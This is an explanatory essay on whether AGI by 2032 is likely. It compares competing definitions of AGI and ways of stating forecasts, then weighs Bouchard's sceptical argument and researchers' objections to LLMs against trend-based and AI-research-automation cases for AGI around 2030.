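# Is it too early to be confident that AGI will arrive by 2032?

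## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ enormously. In October 2025, the writer Yarrow Bouchard argued that the chance of AGI by late 2032 is well below 0.1%. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much faster progress. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably exist at some point in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

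This gap comes partly from disagreement about machines and partly from differences in what people mean by "AGI" and "confident" and in how they report forecasts.

### How present systems are trained and run

The dispute is mostly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and then receive further training. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists four drivers of LLM progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation while the model answers, and the software that turns a model into an agent.

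Pretraining comes first and covers the most material. Training software splits a huge body of text into short pieces called tokens, and the network gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The software then shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network picks up whatever regularities make the next token easier to predict, including those of grammar and chemistry, which nobody programs in.

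A network at this stage continues text, which may not be what a user wants. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer grades them, and the software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. The scorer can be a program that runs tests on code or checks a mathematical answer against a known one. Grading a business plan or a choice of research topic takes far more work, and graders may disagree. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, explained in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that reinforcement learning goes faster with a better pretrained model because the model makes fewer mistakes.

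Once training ends, the model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can still do better on a hard problem by using more computation, for instance by producing pages of intermediate working before it answers. In an agent, ordinary software passes the model's commands to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and feeds the results back as new text, repeating this loop until the job is finished. The agent can also write notes to files and read them later, which gives it a kind of memory without changing its parameters.

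This has made a large difference. In late 2023, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's model Claude was a chatbot that could not view photographs or search the internet. By late 2025, Anthropic was reporting that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a complete workplace chat application. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that staff at leading AI companies now hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, but that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

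### What would count as AGI

The term AGI began in technical papers, but its meaning has since shifted, according to *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI already exists, but he defined it as an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, uses a much more demanding definition. In remarks reproduced in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026), he asked for physical skill and every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics on the scale of general relativity.

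A written definition is less helpful if its terms are loose. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers and defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% said AGI already exists under that definition. The respondents had to decide for themselves how wide the range of tasks must be.

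Other forecasters have tried to be stricter. The AI Futures Project has mostly replaced the word AGI with named milestones, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives each one a hypothetical test. When the group still uses the word, as in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it means the milestone it calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, asks about two milestones, one framed around tasks and one around occupations. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters, includes a price limit in its definition, according to Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term, so nobody can say in advance what would make the prediction wrong.

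| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test or threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchard's AGI | AI that thinks, learns and solves problems as people do | At least human level in data efficiency, reliability, adaptability to new problems and originality. If a person can learn something from one example, AGI must too |
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | With 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, work goes as fast as it would with human coders and no AI |
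| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Passes the AC test and, with 1% of the computing power, chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of top researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
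| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | AI that beats strong experts at most non-physical work | Better than top-10% experts at 90% of such tasks, at no more than five times the human cost |
| "All tasks" | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Without human help |
| "All occupations" | For any occupation, somebody could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people | Counts what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it |

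In plain terms, AGI means AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. This definition is closest to TED-AI but slightly less demanding, since most people are not top experts.

One system could pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a system does a job as well as any expert but costs three times as much as the person it replaces. It meets the Forecasting Research Institute's price limit but fails both AI Impacts definitions, which require it to be cheaper than the person. A system that can do every remote job in the country but cannot repair a roof would count as TED-AI but fall short of "all tasks".

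A more important case concerns learning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project suspects that present systems may remain well below people in data efficiency (how much they learn from each example) and continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after release). In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo nevertheless argued that much larger versions of these systems might automate all or almost all of AI research. Thousands of copies would gather experience that one copy could not, and developers could regularly update the parameters or quickly build new training exercises for missing skills. If Kokotajlo is right, a Superhuman AI Researcher could need a thousand examples where a person needs one, and it would then fail the first condition of Bouchard's definition.

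Two people could both expect that system in 2029 and human-level data efficiency in 2040. If one uses "AGI" for the research system and the other uses it as Bouchard does, their AGI forecasts will differ by eleven years even though they agree about what will happen.

The dispute is partly about words, but it is also about facts that evidence can bear on. Bouchard chose the four conditions believing that only a system that meets them could plausibly automate all human labour. Kokotajlo thinks that enough experience and computing power might make up for poor learning, at least in AI research.

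Even professional researchers give very different dates when the wording changes. AI Impacts ran its most recent survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do "all tasks" by 2042 and "all occupations" by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap is odd because occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. The previous survey had a gap of about 70 years, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) calls surprising. The researchers who run the series still do not quite know why the gap appears. A single date from either question is therefore weak evidence of what the field believes.

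All of these milestones concern what a system could do. How long its effects would take to follow is a separate question. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that people who talk about AI "timelines" may mean the arrival of the first system with a given ability, its first large effect on the physical world, or the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. "AGI by 2032" refers to the first of these, so a system could meet the definition in December 2032 while work in most offices had not changed.

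### Median, mode and probability by a date

A forecaster who is unsure of the date spreads probability over many years, and there are several ways to summarize that spread as one number. For example, someone might give AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 9% in 2030, 7% in 2031 and 6% in 2032, with the remaining 37% on later years or never. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, is the end of 2030. The probability of arrival by the end of 2032 is 63%. A newspaper could report this person as predicting 2027 or 2030, and either report would omit the 37% chance of no AGI by the end of 2032.

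In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario built around the year it considered most likely for AGI. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, and that of a co-author, Eli Lifland, was 2031. When the group released a new model at the end of that year, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with an output of the new model based on median settings, and reported the difference as a change of mind. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected them and added that the group "cannot confidently predict a specific year". Its forecasts had moved later, but the proper comparison for Kokotajlo was between his medians, which went from 2028 to December 2030.

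The median also doesn't show how long the tail is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive, though they have since revised the dates. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, a little over two years later. Yet Kokotajlo was 90% sure of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070. For this reason, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends that reporters give two points on the curve. The surveyed researchers' combined answers to the two wordings of the question gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

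The useful number here is the probability that AGI will arrive by 2032. A forecaster whose median is 2034 may still give AGI a 45% chance of arriving by 2032. Survey designers can ask for this probability directly, or they can ask for the year by which AGI has a given chance of arriving, such as 50%. The answers should be consistent, but in practice they differ noticeably, which is one reason the AI Futures Project puts little trust in surveys of experts.

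### What it means to be confident, and when it is too early

Some people who are confident about AGI by 2032 may mean only that it is a real possibility, with perhaps a 10% chance, which governments and companies ought to plan for. Others mean that it is more likely than not, so their median arrival date is no later than the end of 2032. Still others mean that it is nearly certain, with a probability of 95% or above. Each claim requires much stronger evidence than the one before, and people often switch between them when arguing about AGI.

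Mowshowitz considers it a clear mistake to give superintelligence no meaningful chance of arriving in 2027, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50% and worries that people have begun to treat a possibility as the baseline. Lifland and colleagues call that milestone likely in 2027, but their estimates for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. So even one of the most aggressive published forecasts does not support near certainty about 2027. Their figure for the end of 2032 has to be higher because it includes five more years. It also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, whereas the question about 2032 includes the chance that somebody does.

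Confidence is premature when the available evidence does not support the stated probability, whatever happens later. Someone who is certain that a fair die will not land on six is overconfident on every throw, even though they will be right five times out of six. Similarly, someone who says in 2026 that AGI is certain by 2032 may be proved right in 2029 and still have had no grounds for certainty. A forecast of 0.1% would also remain poorly founded if 2032 ended without AGI.

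A common mistake is to treat good evidence for one claim as if it supported another. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, estimated in autumn 2026 that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and several forecasters then moved their dates for superintelligence earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern the automation of AI research. They don't show whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, which people with later forecasts usually doubt. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's numbers and still be unsure about TED-AI.

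Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much evidence an extreme forecast needs. The odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To go from even odds to 99% confidence in AGI by 2032, a forecaster needs evidence 99 times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it does not. Someone who goes from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 0.1% (1 to 999) needs similarly strong evidence, 111 times as probable if AGI does not arrive by 2032 as if it does. Bouchard's figure is lower still, so it needs evidence at least that strong unless AGI by 2032 was already very improbable at the start.

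## The case that AGI by 2032 is very unlikely

Bouchard thinks that evidence this strong exists. Her argument, which she published in October and November 2025, runs as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from little experience. A large store of skills is no substitute.
2. LLMs learn slowly and cope badly with problems unlike those in their training data.
3. Scaling (using more computing power, data and parameters) repairs neither weakness, and its inputs are running short.
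4. Test scores hide these weaknesses, but the small economic gains from AI reveal them.
5. AGI therefore needs a new approach.
6. A new approach is extremely unlikely to go from first idea to working AGI in seven years.
7. AGI by the end of 2032 is therefore extremely unlikely.

### Skill and the speed of learning

The main example in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025) compares human players of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, with AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind built to play it. AlphaStar first imitated recordings of 971,000 human games, about 18 years of continuous play if a typical game lasts ten minutes. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard deliberately overestimates human practice at 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years of continuous play. Even so, AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times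 as much.

Speed matters because opponents change their tactics, and AlphaStar did not keep learning after training. Bouchard thinks a five-game match favours the program, but a series of 100 games over a month would favour a human professional, who would find and exploit its weaknesses. She argues that nearly all jobs involve this kind of continuous change.

The comparison is weaker evidence about LLMs than it looks. AlphaStar was not a language model and started with no general knowledge, whereas a person who opens StarCraft for the first time already knows what armies, walls and maps are. The 2,500 figure therefore reflects both slow learning and a lack of background knowledge. Pretraining gives LLMs a lot of that knowledge, so their disadvantage relative to humans could be much smaller.

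People who expect AGI soon often accept that machines learn slowly, but say developers can supply the extra experience. Bouchard replies that for many skills, nobody has recorded that experience. Few recordings of psychotherapy exist because patients expect privacy, business negotiations happen behind closed doors, and a tool that only one factory uses may not appear in any video. She also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much as developers already have would take five times the world's yearly electricity. And a system that catches up through a huge amount of practice falls behind again when the job changes, which happens constantly in research.

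Bouchard discounts high test scores for two reasons. Test designers usually want software to do the marking, which rules out most intellectual work. They also choose questions that current models can partly answer, because a test on which every model scores zero can't be used to compare them. She prefers to look at paid work, but her evidence there was limited even in 2025. It consisted mainly of a METR experiment in which an AI assistant slowed programmers by 19%, and a study of customer support in which the most experienced workers became less productive. She has even less evidence for the seven-year premise, which she has called an intuition from watching the field.

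### The problems said to be unsolved

Bouchard names six research problems that stand between current systems and AGI: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. She thinks LLMs have made no progress on any of them. In a later comment citing this list, she put the chance of AGI in the next decade at much less than 0.01%.

Hierarchical planning means planning at several levels of detail. Someone who wants a sandwich decides to get bread from the kitchen, but works out each footstep only while walking there. If a cat is in the way, they can step around it without changing the rest of the plan. A planner without levels that can choose among 10 movements at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to consider, which is too many to search. If it first splits the job into ten sub-goals of ten steps each, every sub-goal has 10¹⁰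 sequences, for a total of 10¹¹. The hard part is finding useful sub-goals without a person to supply them.

LLMs have clearly improved at planning. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, they can now carry out many long, complicated tasks without human oversight, though they are still often unreliable on work with many steps. So Bouchard's claim of no progress is out of date for planning, at least for tasks done on a computer.

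Continual learning is difficult because a network stores all its skills in the same parameters. Training on a new task changes parameters that older skills depend on, and those skills can be lost, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An agent that writes notes to itself avoids this problem, but a note helps only if the model later finds it and can act on it.

Data efficiency and generalization overlap. An image classifier may need 1,000 photographs of bananas to recognize most new photographs of them, and may still fail on a cartoon banana. A child who has seen a few bananas can recognize them in both photographs and cartoons.

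Reliability matters more as jobs get longer. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and it cannot correct them. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 90%. Agents that check their own work can do better than this, but checking helps most where a wrong answer is easy to spot.

### Four technical objections to LLMs

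Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is most concerned with the problem of learning from video. An LLM can list every possible next token, but a video has far too many possible next frames to list, and most of the differences between them are unpredictable details, such as how each leaf moves in the wind. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun argues that video generators hide this problem by inventing plausible details. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he accepts that LLMs are good at code and mathematics because both involve predictable sequences. He usually contrasts these with driving, which a teenager learns in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can.

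His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Networks called encoders turn two parts of a video, x and y, into shorter lists of numbers, s(x) and s(y). A predictor network then estimates s(y) from s(x), and training reduces the distance between the estimate and the actual s(y). The encoder can therefore leave out the leaves and keep the position of the car. An encoder that gave the same numbers for every video would make prediction perfect but learn nothing, so the training method has to prevent this. If the predictor also took actions into account, an agent could plan by predicting the result of each possible action and choosing the one that came closest to its goal. LeCun calls such a predictor a world model.

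Early results from world models are modest. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had not seen before, and French Tech Journal reports that models of this family can flag physically impossible events in video. But Transformer points out that planning with world models is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks.

LeCun's driving example also concerns physical skill, which AGI does not require if it means matching people at intellectual work. Under that definition, his objection applies only if office work needs the same kind of world model as driving. Supporters of world models suspect it does. An employee launching a product in a new market, for example, must break the goal into steps and foresee the effects of each. These supporters think LLMs are unreliable at this because they have a poor grasp of cause and effect.

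Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner and a founder of modern reinforcement learning, is more concerned with how LLMs learn. *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验* (金, 2026) reports a July speech in which Sutton defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting behaviour. He argued that a model that imitates human text has no goal and gets no reward to show whether its behaviour worked. It also depends on human data, and developers have used up many of the best sources. An agent that learned from its own actions would keep generating new data. His criticism applies more to pretraining than to the reinforcement learning that follows it, which does reward success.

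But that reinforcement learning normally ends before people use the model, and Sutton thinks learning should never end. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant correction. Sutton thinks that LLMs are roughly a quarter of intelligence and that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He and Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company whose long-term target is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

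Sutton thinks discovery requires a system to produce variations, evaluate them and keep the good ones, and that plain generative AI cannot do the evaluating. But The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real* reports that he considers some existing systems capable of "true discovery". They include AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that software can check, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which is built around an LLM. His objection therefore doesn't rule out discovery by LLMs paired with a good checker, and is strongest for work with no external check on whether an idea is good.

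François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, judges intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two chess programs play equally well, he would consider the one that needed far fewer practice games and less built-in knowledge of chess more intelligent, though a chess tournament would not reveal the difference. His tests therefore present unfamiliar puzzles whose rules the solver has to work out. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) argued that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on "true generalization". He still described current models as limited in novel situations when he launched ARC-AGI-3, according to Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*.

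Chollet's preferred route to AGI combines neural networks with program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that reproduces the examples it is given. If three pairs of pictures each show a shape and its mirror image, the program "flip left to right" reproduces all three and works on a fourth without further training. The number of possible programs is enormous, so a neural network would suggest which to try first.

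Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves. He mainly objects that they do well on problems similar to their training examples but fail unpredictably on less similar ones. He wants hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit rules. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) adds that AI still makes things up, and that it has solved approximately none of the ten sample challenges he set at the end of 2024.

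By November 2026 Marcus was arguing that the industry had adopted his idea without admitting it. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports his view that companies have surrounded their LLMs with conventional programming since late 2023. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published an example, the more than 500,000 lines of code around the model in Claude Code. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of that code was infrastructure around the basic agent loop.

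If Marcus is right about this, companies are already taking a version of the route he favours, so his objection to pure neural networks gives less reason to expect a long delay. But their systems have only a limited resemblance to older rule-based AI, in which programmers wrote an expert's knowledge into the rules. The code around an LLM mostly manages permissions, tools and memory, while the model supplies the knowledge of the subject.

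### Rejecting the route and rejecting the date

All four remain sceptical of LLMs. In 2026, Gamble asked LeCun in *AI for the Real World* whether present models would reach human-level intelligence, and LeCun answered "Absolutely no". In a 2025 survey, 76% of AI experts also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But the dates the four predict support Bouchard much less than their technical arguments do.

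| Person | Date or probability given | What it implies for 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | In 2024: at least a decade, and probably much more | AGI arrives in 2034 or later |
| Sutton | In 2024: a 25% chance that people will "understand intelligence" by 2030 | AGI by 2032 is possible, though building it may take longer than understanding it |
| Chollet | In 2025: about five years, down from about ten | AGI arrives around 2030 |
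| Marcus | In 2026: not this decade; agrees with an estimate of five to ten years | AGI arrives between 2031 and 2036 |

Only LeCun's date falls entirely after 2032. He has also said that five to ten years would be possible if everything went well, but he thought it almost certainly wouldn't. Chollet still objects to LLMs, but he moved his date closer because he expects a different approach to get there quickly. Sutton described 2030 as something to strive for while knowing that "we probably won't succeed".

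Marcus took his range from Hassabis's January 2026 forecast. If the probability were spread evenly over the six years from 2031 to 2036, the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 would be one-third, more than 300 times Bouchard's figure. Marcus thinks present systems are "not even close", so he may put more weight on the later years. Hassabis has dropped the forecast and now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Yet in April he still counted continual learning, memory and reasoning among the problems to solve first, so he and Marcus may agree on what is missing but differ by years on how long it will take to develop.

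Bouchard accepts these researchers' criticisms of LLMs but not their optimism about the alternatives. She points out that LeCun, Sutton and Chollet propose different routes, so most of them must be wrong about the key idea unless the answer combines several. That is a good reason to doubt any one route, but having several makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. If four independent routes each had a 5% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 19%.

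Some of these researchers also have money at stake. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University (2026), and Sutton needs backers for Oak Lab. Both gain if investors lose faith in LLMs, while the heads of LLM companies have the opposite incentive.

### The argument without its outdated examples

Some of Bouchard's evidence is out of date. In November 2025 she asked why LLMs had not produced a single correct new idea in any academic field, and doubted that even a millionfold increase in scale would change this. By the summer of 2026, AI had proved dozens of new theorems. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how these proofs led one forecaster to reconsider a January prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Bouchard's examples of failing agents and disappointed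 employers are also about 2025 systems.

The argument does not need those examples. A version that takes account of what AI can now do would run like this:

1. To match people at nearly all intellectual work, a system must learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience. These include tasks for which nobody has much data or a cheap way to check the answer.
2. Present systems succeed mainly where they have plenty of data or a cheap check, and this success carries over only weakly to other work.
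3. More computing power, more training and better surrounding software will not close the gap by the end of 2032.
4. No other approach will close it by then either, including those already under way and any that AI helps to invent.

New theorems refute the stronger claim that LLMs can only repeat what they have read, but they don't refute this version, because software can check a proof.

A single worker plausibly needs to learn from little experience. The need is less obvious for a company running thousands of copies of one model, because the copies could pool what they learn, as Kokotajlo suggests. The claim about scaling is also disputed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the "age of scaling" ended in 2025 and that progress again depends on new research ideas. Transformer counters that scaling still works well and that there is little hard evidence it will stop soon.

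The claim that no other approach will arrive in time is the hardest to support, because it covers every known alternative, every combination of them, and ideas nobody has published yet. The technical objections to LLMs don't support it. Someone could accept everything LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Marcus say about the limits of LLMs and still give AGI by 2032 a 20% chance, because one of the alternatives might work. To justify 0.1%, Bouchard needs to be almost certain both that improved LLMs will fall short and that nothing else will succeed in time.

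## The case for AGI by about 2030

People who expect AGI by about 2030 think that improved LLMs could reach it, or at least help invent whatever does. They have two main arguments. The first, the trend argument, is that the causes of recent progress will keep operating for several more years. The second, the feedback argument, is that AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI, so progress will speed up.

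### Four drivers at once

Todd made the trend argument in *The case for AGI by 2030* (April 2025). He expected all four drivers of LLM progress to continue until 2028, and perhaps until 2032.

Larger base models come from what Todd calls effective compute, computing power multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. He estimated it was growing twelvefold a year. Over about five years, that growth produces the roughly 300,000-fold increase between GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students in college entrance exams. Todd expected another increase of that size by around 2028.

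Developers use reinforcement learning to teach a base model to reason. Todd's main example is GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer and other people can't, even with half an hour of internet searching. In 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing. In 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into a reasoning model, o1, which scored 70%, about the same as the PhDs. The method also generates its own training data. Developers train the next model on the solutions that reached a correct answer, and that model can then solve harder problems.

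Letting an LLM think for longer used to make little difference, because its mistakes piled up after about a minute's worth of reasoning. Todd estimated that o1 could usefully reason for the equivalent of an hour. Developers can also run a model a thousand times on one problem and take the most common answer.

SWE-bench Verified tests AI on real programming problems, most of which take a person less than an hour. GPT-4 could solve almost none of them by itself, but it solved about 20% when it ran inside simple agent software, which lets a model act over many steps. In similar software, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50%, and OpenAI's o3 reportedly solved more than 70%.

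Those scores show how the drivers combine. GPT-4 made little progress without the software, and better models then scored much higher with it. One reason is that a small gain in reliability at each step makes a model much more likely to finish a long task.

The drivers also strengthen each other. A better base model speeds up reinforcement learning, as Brockman pointed out, and the resulting model can reason for longer before it makes a mistake. Developers then use the best answers from that long reasoning to train a model that can give them quickly. They also train models on records of the tasks that agents complete.

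All of this works best when software can check the answer. Todd also expected some improvement in areas such as business strategy and writing, and noted that o1 had improved at legal reasoning, but he called the size of this effect a crucial question. The updated version of Bouchard's argument relies on the same gap between tasks software can check and tasks it can't.

Todd extended the trends to 2028 and projected AI that would have expert knowledge of every field, reason better than humans and complete software projects that take people several weeks. He also expected at least one new driver of progress by then, since one had appeared every year or two. He cared less about whether such a system would count as AGI than about whether it could speed up AI research.

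### Automating AI research first

AI research is a natural place for automation to start. It happens almost entirely on computers, AI researchers understand it better than any other job, and an AI company can use its own models without waiting for customers to adopt them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the early stages of this automation at the company. Staff first wrote code by hand, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 had agents that could write and edit entire files.

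*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might continue at a fictional company called OpenBrain. It uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up the company's research. A multiplier of 3 means that one week of research on algorithms with AI achieves as much as three weeks without it, including the time spent waiting for experiments.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's AI can do | Progress multiplier |
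|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Solves well-specified coding problems very quickly, but is bad at even simple long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Designs and runs experiments almost as well as top experts, but chooses them only as well as a below-average company scientist | 3 |
| March 2027 | Does all coding better than the best human engineers | 4 |
| Mid-2027 | Does most of the company's research | 10 |

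The multiplier covers only algorithms, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, a multiplier of 4 makes overall progress 2.5 times as fast.

The March 2027 figure looks low, given that OpenBrain by then has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed. But experiments still need computing power, and somebody has to decide which ones are worth running. OpenBrain therefore uses its coders to build exercises that teach this judgement, which researchers call research taste. Thousands of copies of the model get chips and a research problem, and score higher for more impressive progress. According to a summary of *AI 2027*, the company has an AI researcher better than any human later in the year, and AI outperforms people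 at everything by the end of 2027.

Because of this sequence, people who accept the feedback argument don't think humans must first solve every problem on Bouchard's list. Data efficiency is on that list, but in the scenario AI matches people on it only in late 2027, after thousands of AIs have worked on the problem. Bouchard's claim that a new approach would need more than seven years also assumes something like today's pace of research. At a multiplier of 10, seven years of work on algorithms would take about eight months. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that this pace couldn't last indefinitely, because the field would also reach diminishing returns sooner.

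The step from coding to research is the most doubtful. OpenBrain relies on a method DeepMind used to train AlphaGo to play the board game Go. Developers let a model use a lot of computation to find a good answer, train a new model to produce that answer quickly, and repeat. The rules of Go determine who won, but no such rule exists for research, so the scenario assumes that models will become good at judging work whose quality is partly subjective. Kokotajlo and colleagues recognize that research taste is hard to train because results take a long time to arrive and there is little data. If good judgement depends on learning from few examples, AI may not be able to automate the research that was supposed to enable AI to learn from less data.

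*AI 2027* also described faster progress than most of its authors expected. One of them, the blogger Scott Alexander, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so the pace no longer looks so extreme to the group.

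### Why the years to 2030 matter

Todd argues that the inputs to AI cannot keep growing at their recent rate for long. He expected money, electricity, chip production and the supply of researchers to start limiting growth between about 2028 and 2032. Before then, AI might become useful enough to pay for its own further growth and do some of the research. If it doesn't, progress will slow, and the wait for AGI could become much longer. The leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about two and a half years. Todd calculated that a leap of that size would take more than 14 years if effective compute grew by only 50% a year.

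The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose that in each year from 2027 to 2030, AGI has a 12% chance of arriving if it has not arrived already. It then has a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. If the yearly chance stays at 12%, the total reaches 54% by the end of 2032. If the yearly chance drops to 3% after 2030, the total is only 44% by the end of 2032 and does not reach 50% until about the end of 2036.

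This argument is a good reason to give the next few years more probability than the years after them. It doesn't show how much probability those years should get, because fast growth could end without producing AGI. Todd put the chance of AI with transformative effects by around 2030 at roughly 50%, though his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day. He thought it was clearly overconfident to put the chance of AGI by 2030 below 10%. But his main forecast was for AI that could contribute meaningfully to AI research. He expected AI to take longer to become able to do almost all remote work more cheaply than people.

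### What company leaders expect

The heads of the leading AI companies mostly give dates before 2030. DeepMind's CEO, Hassabis, told Axios in May 2026 that he expected AGI around 2030, and possibly in 2029, because AI agents had made him more confident that the industry was on the right technical path (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). By October he expected it within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*.

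Hassabis's date is striking because his standard for AGI is so demanding. According to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), one test he proposes is whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1901 could make Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) reports that in January he thought AGI still needed one or two real breakthroughs. His forecast therefore depends partly on researchers making those breakthroughs in time.

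Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two years, according to NDTV. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports a bolder claim from July. His most recent remarks, from 1 December, are less specific. He says in Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) that progress accelerated sharply in 2026, that he expects it to accelerate again in 2027, and that people's expectations of AI will have "totally changed" by the end of 2027.

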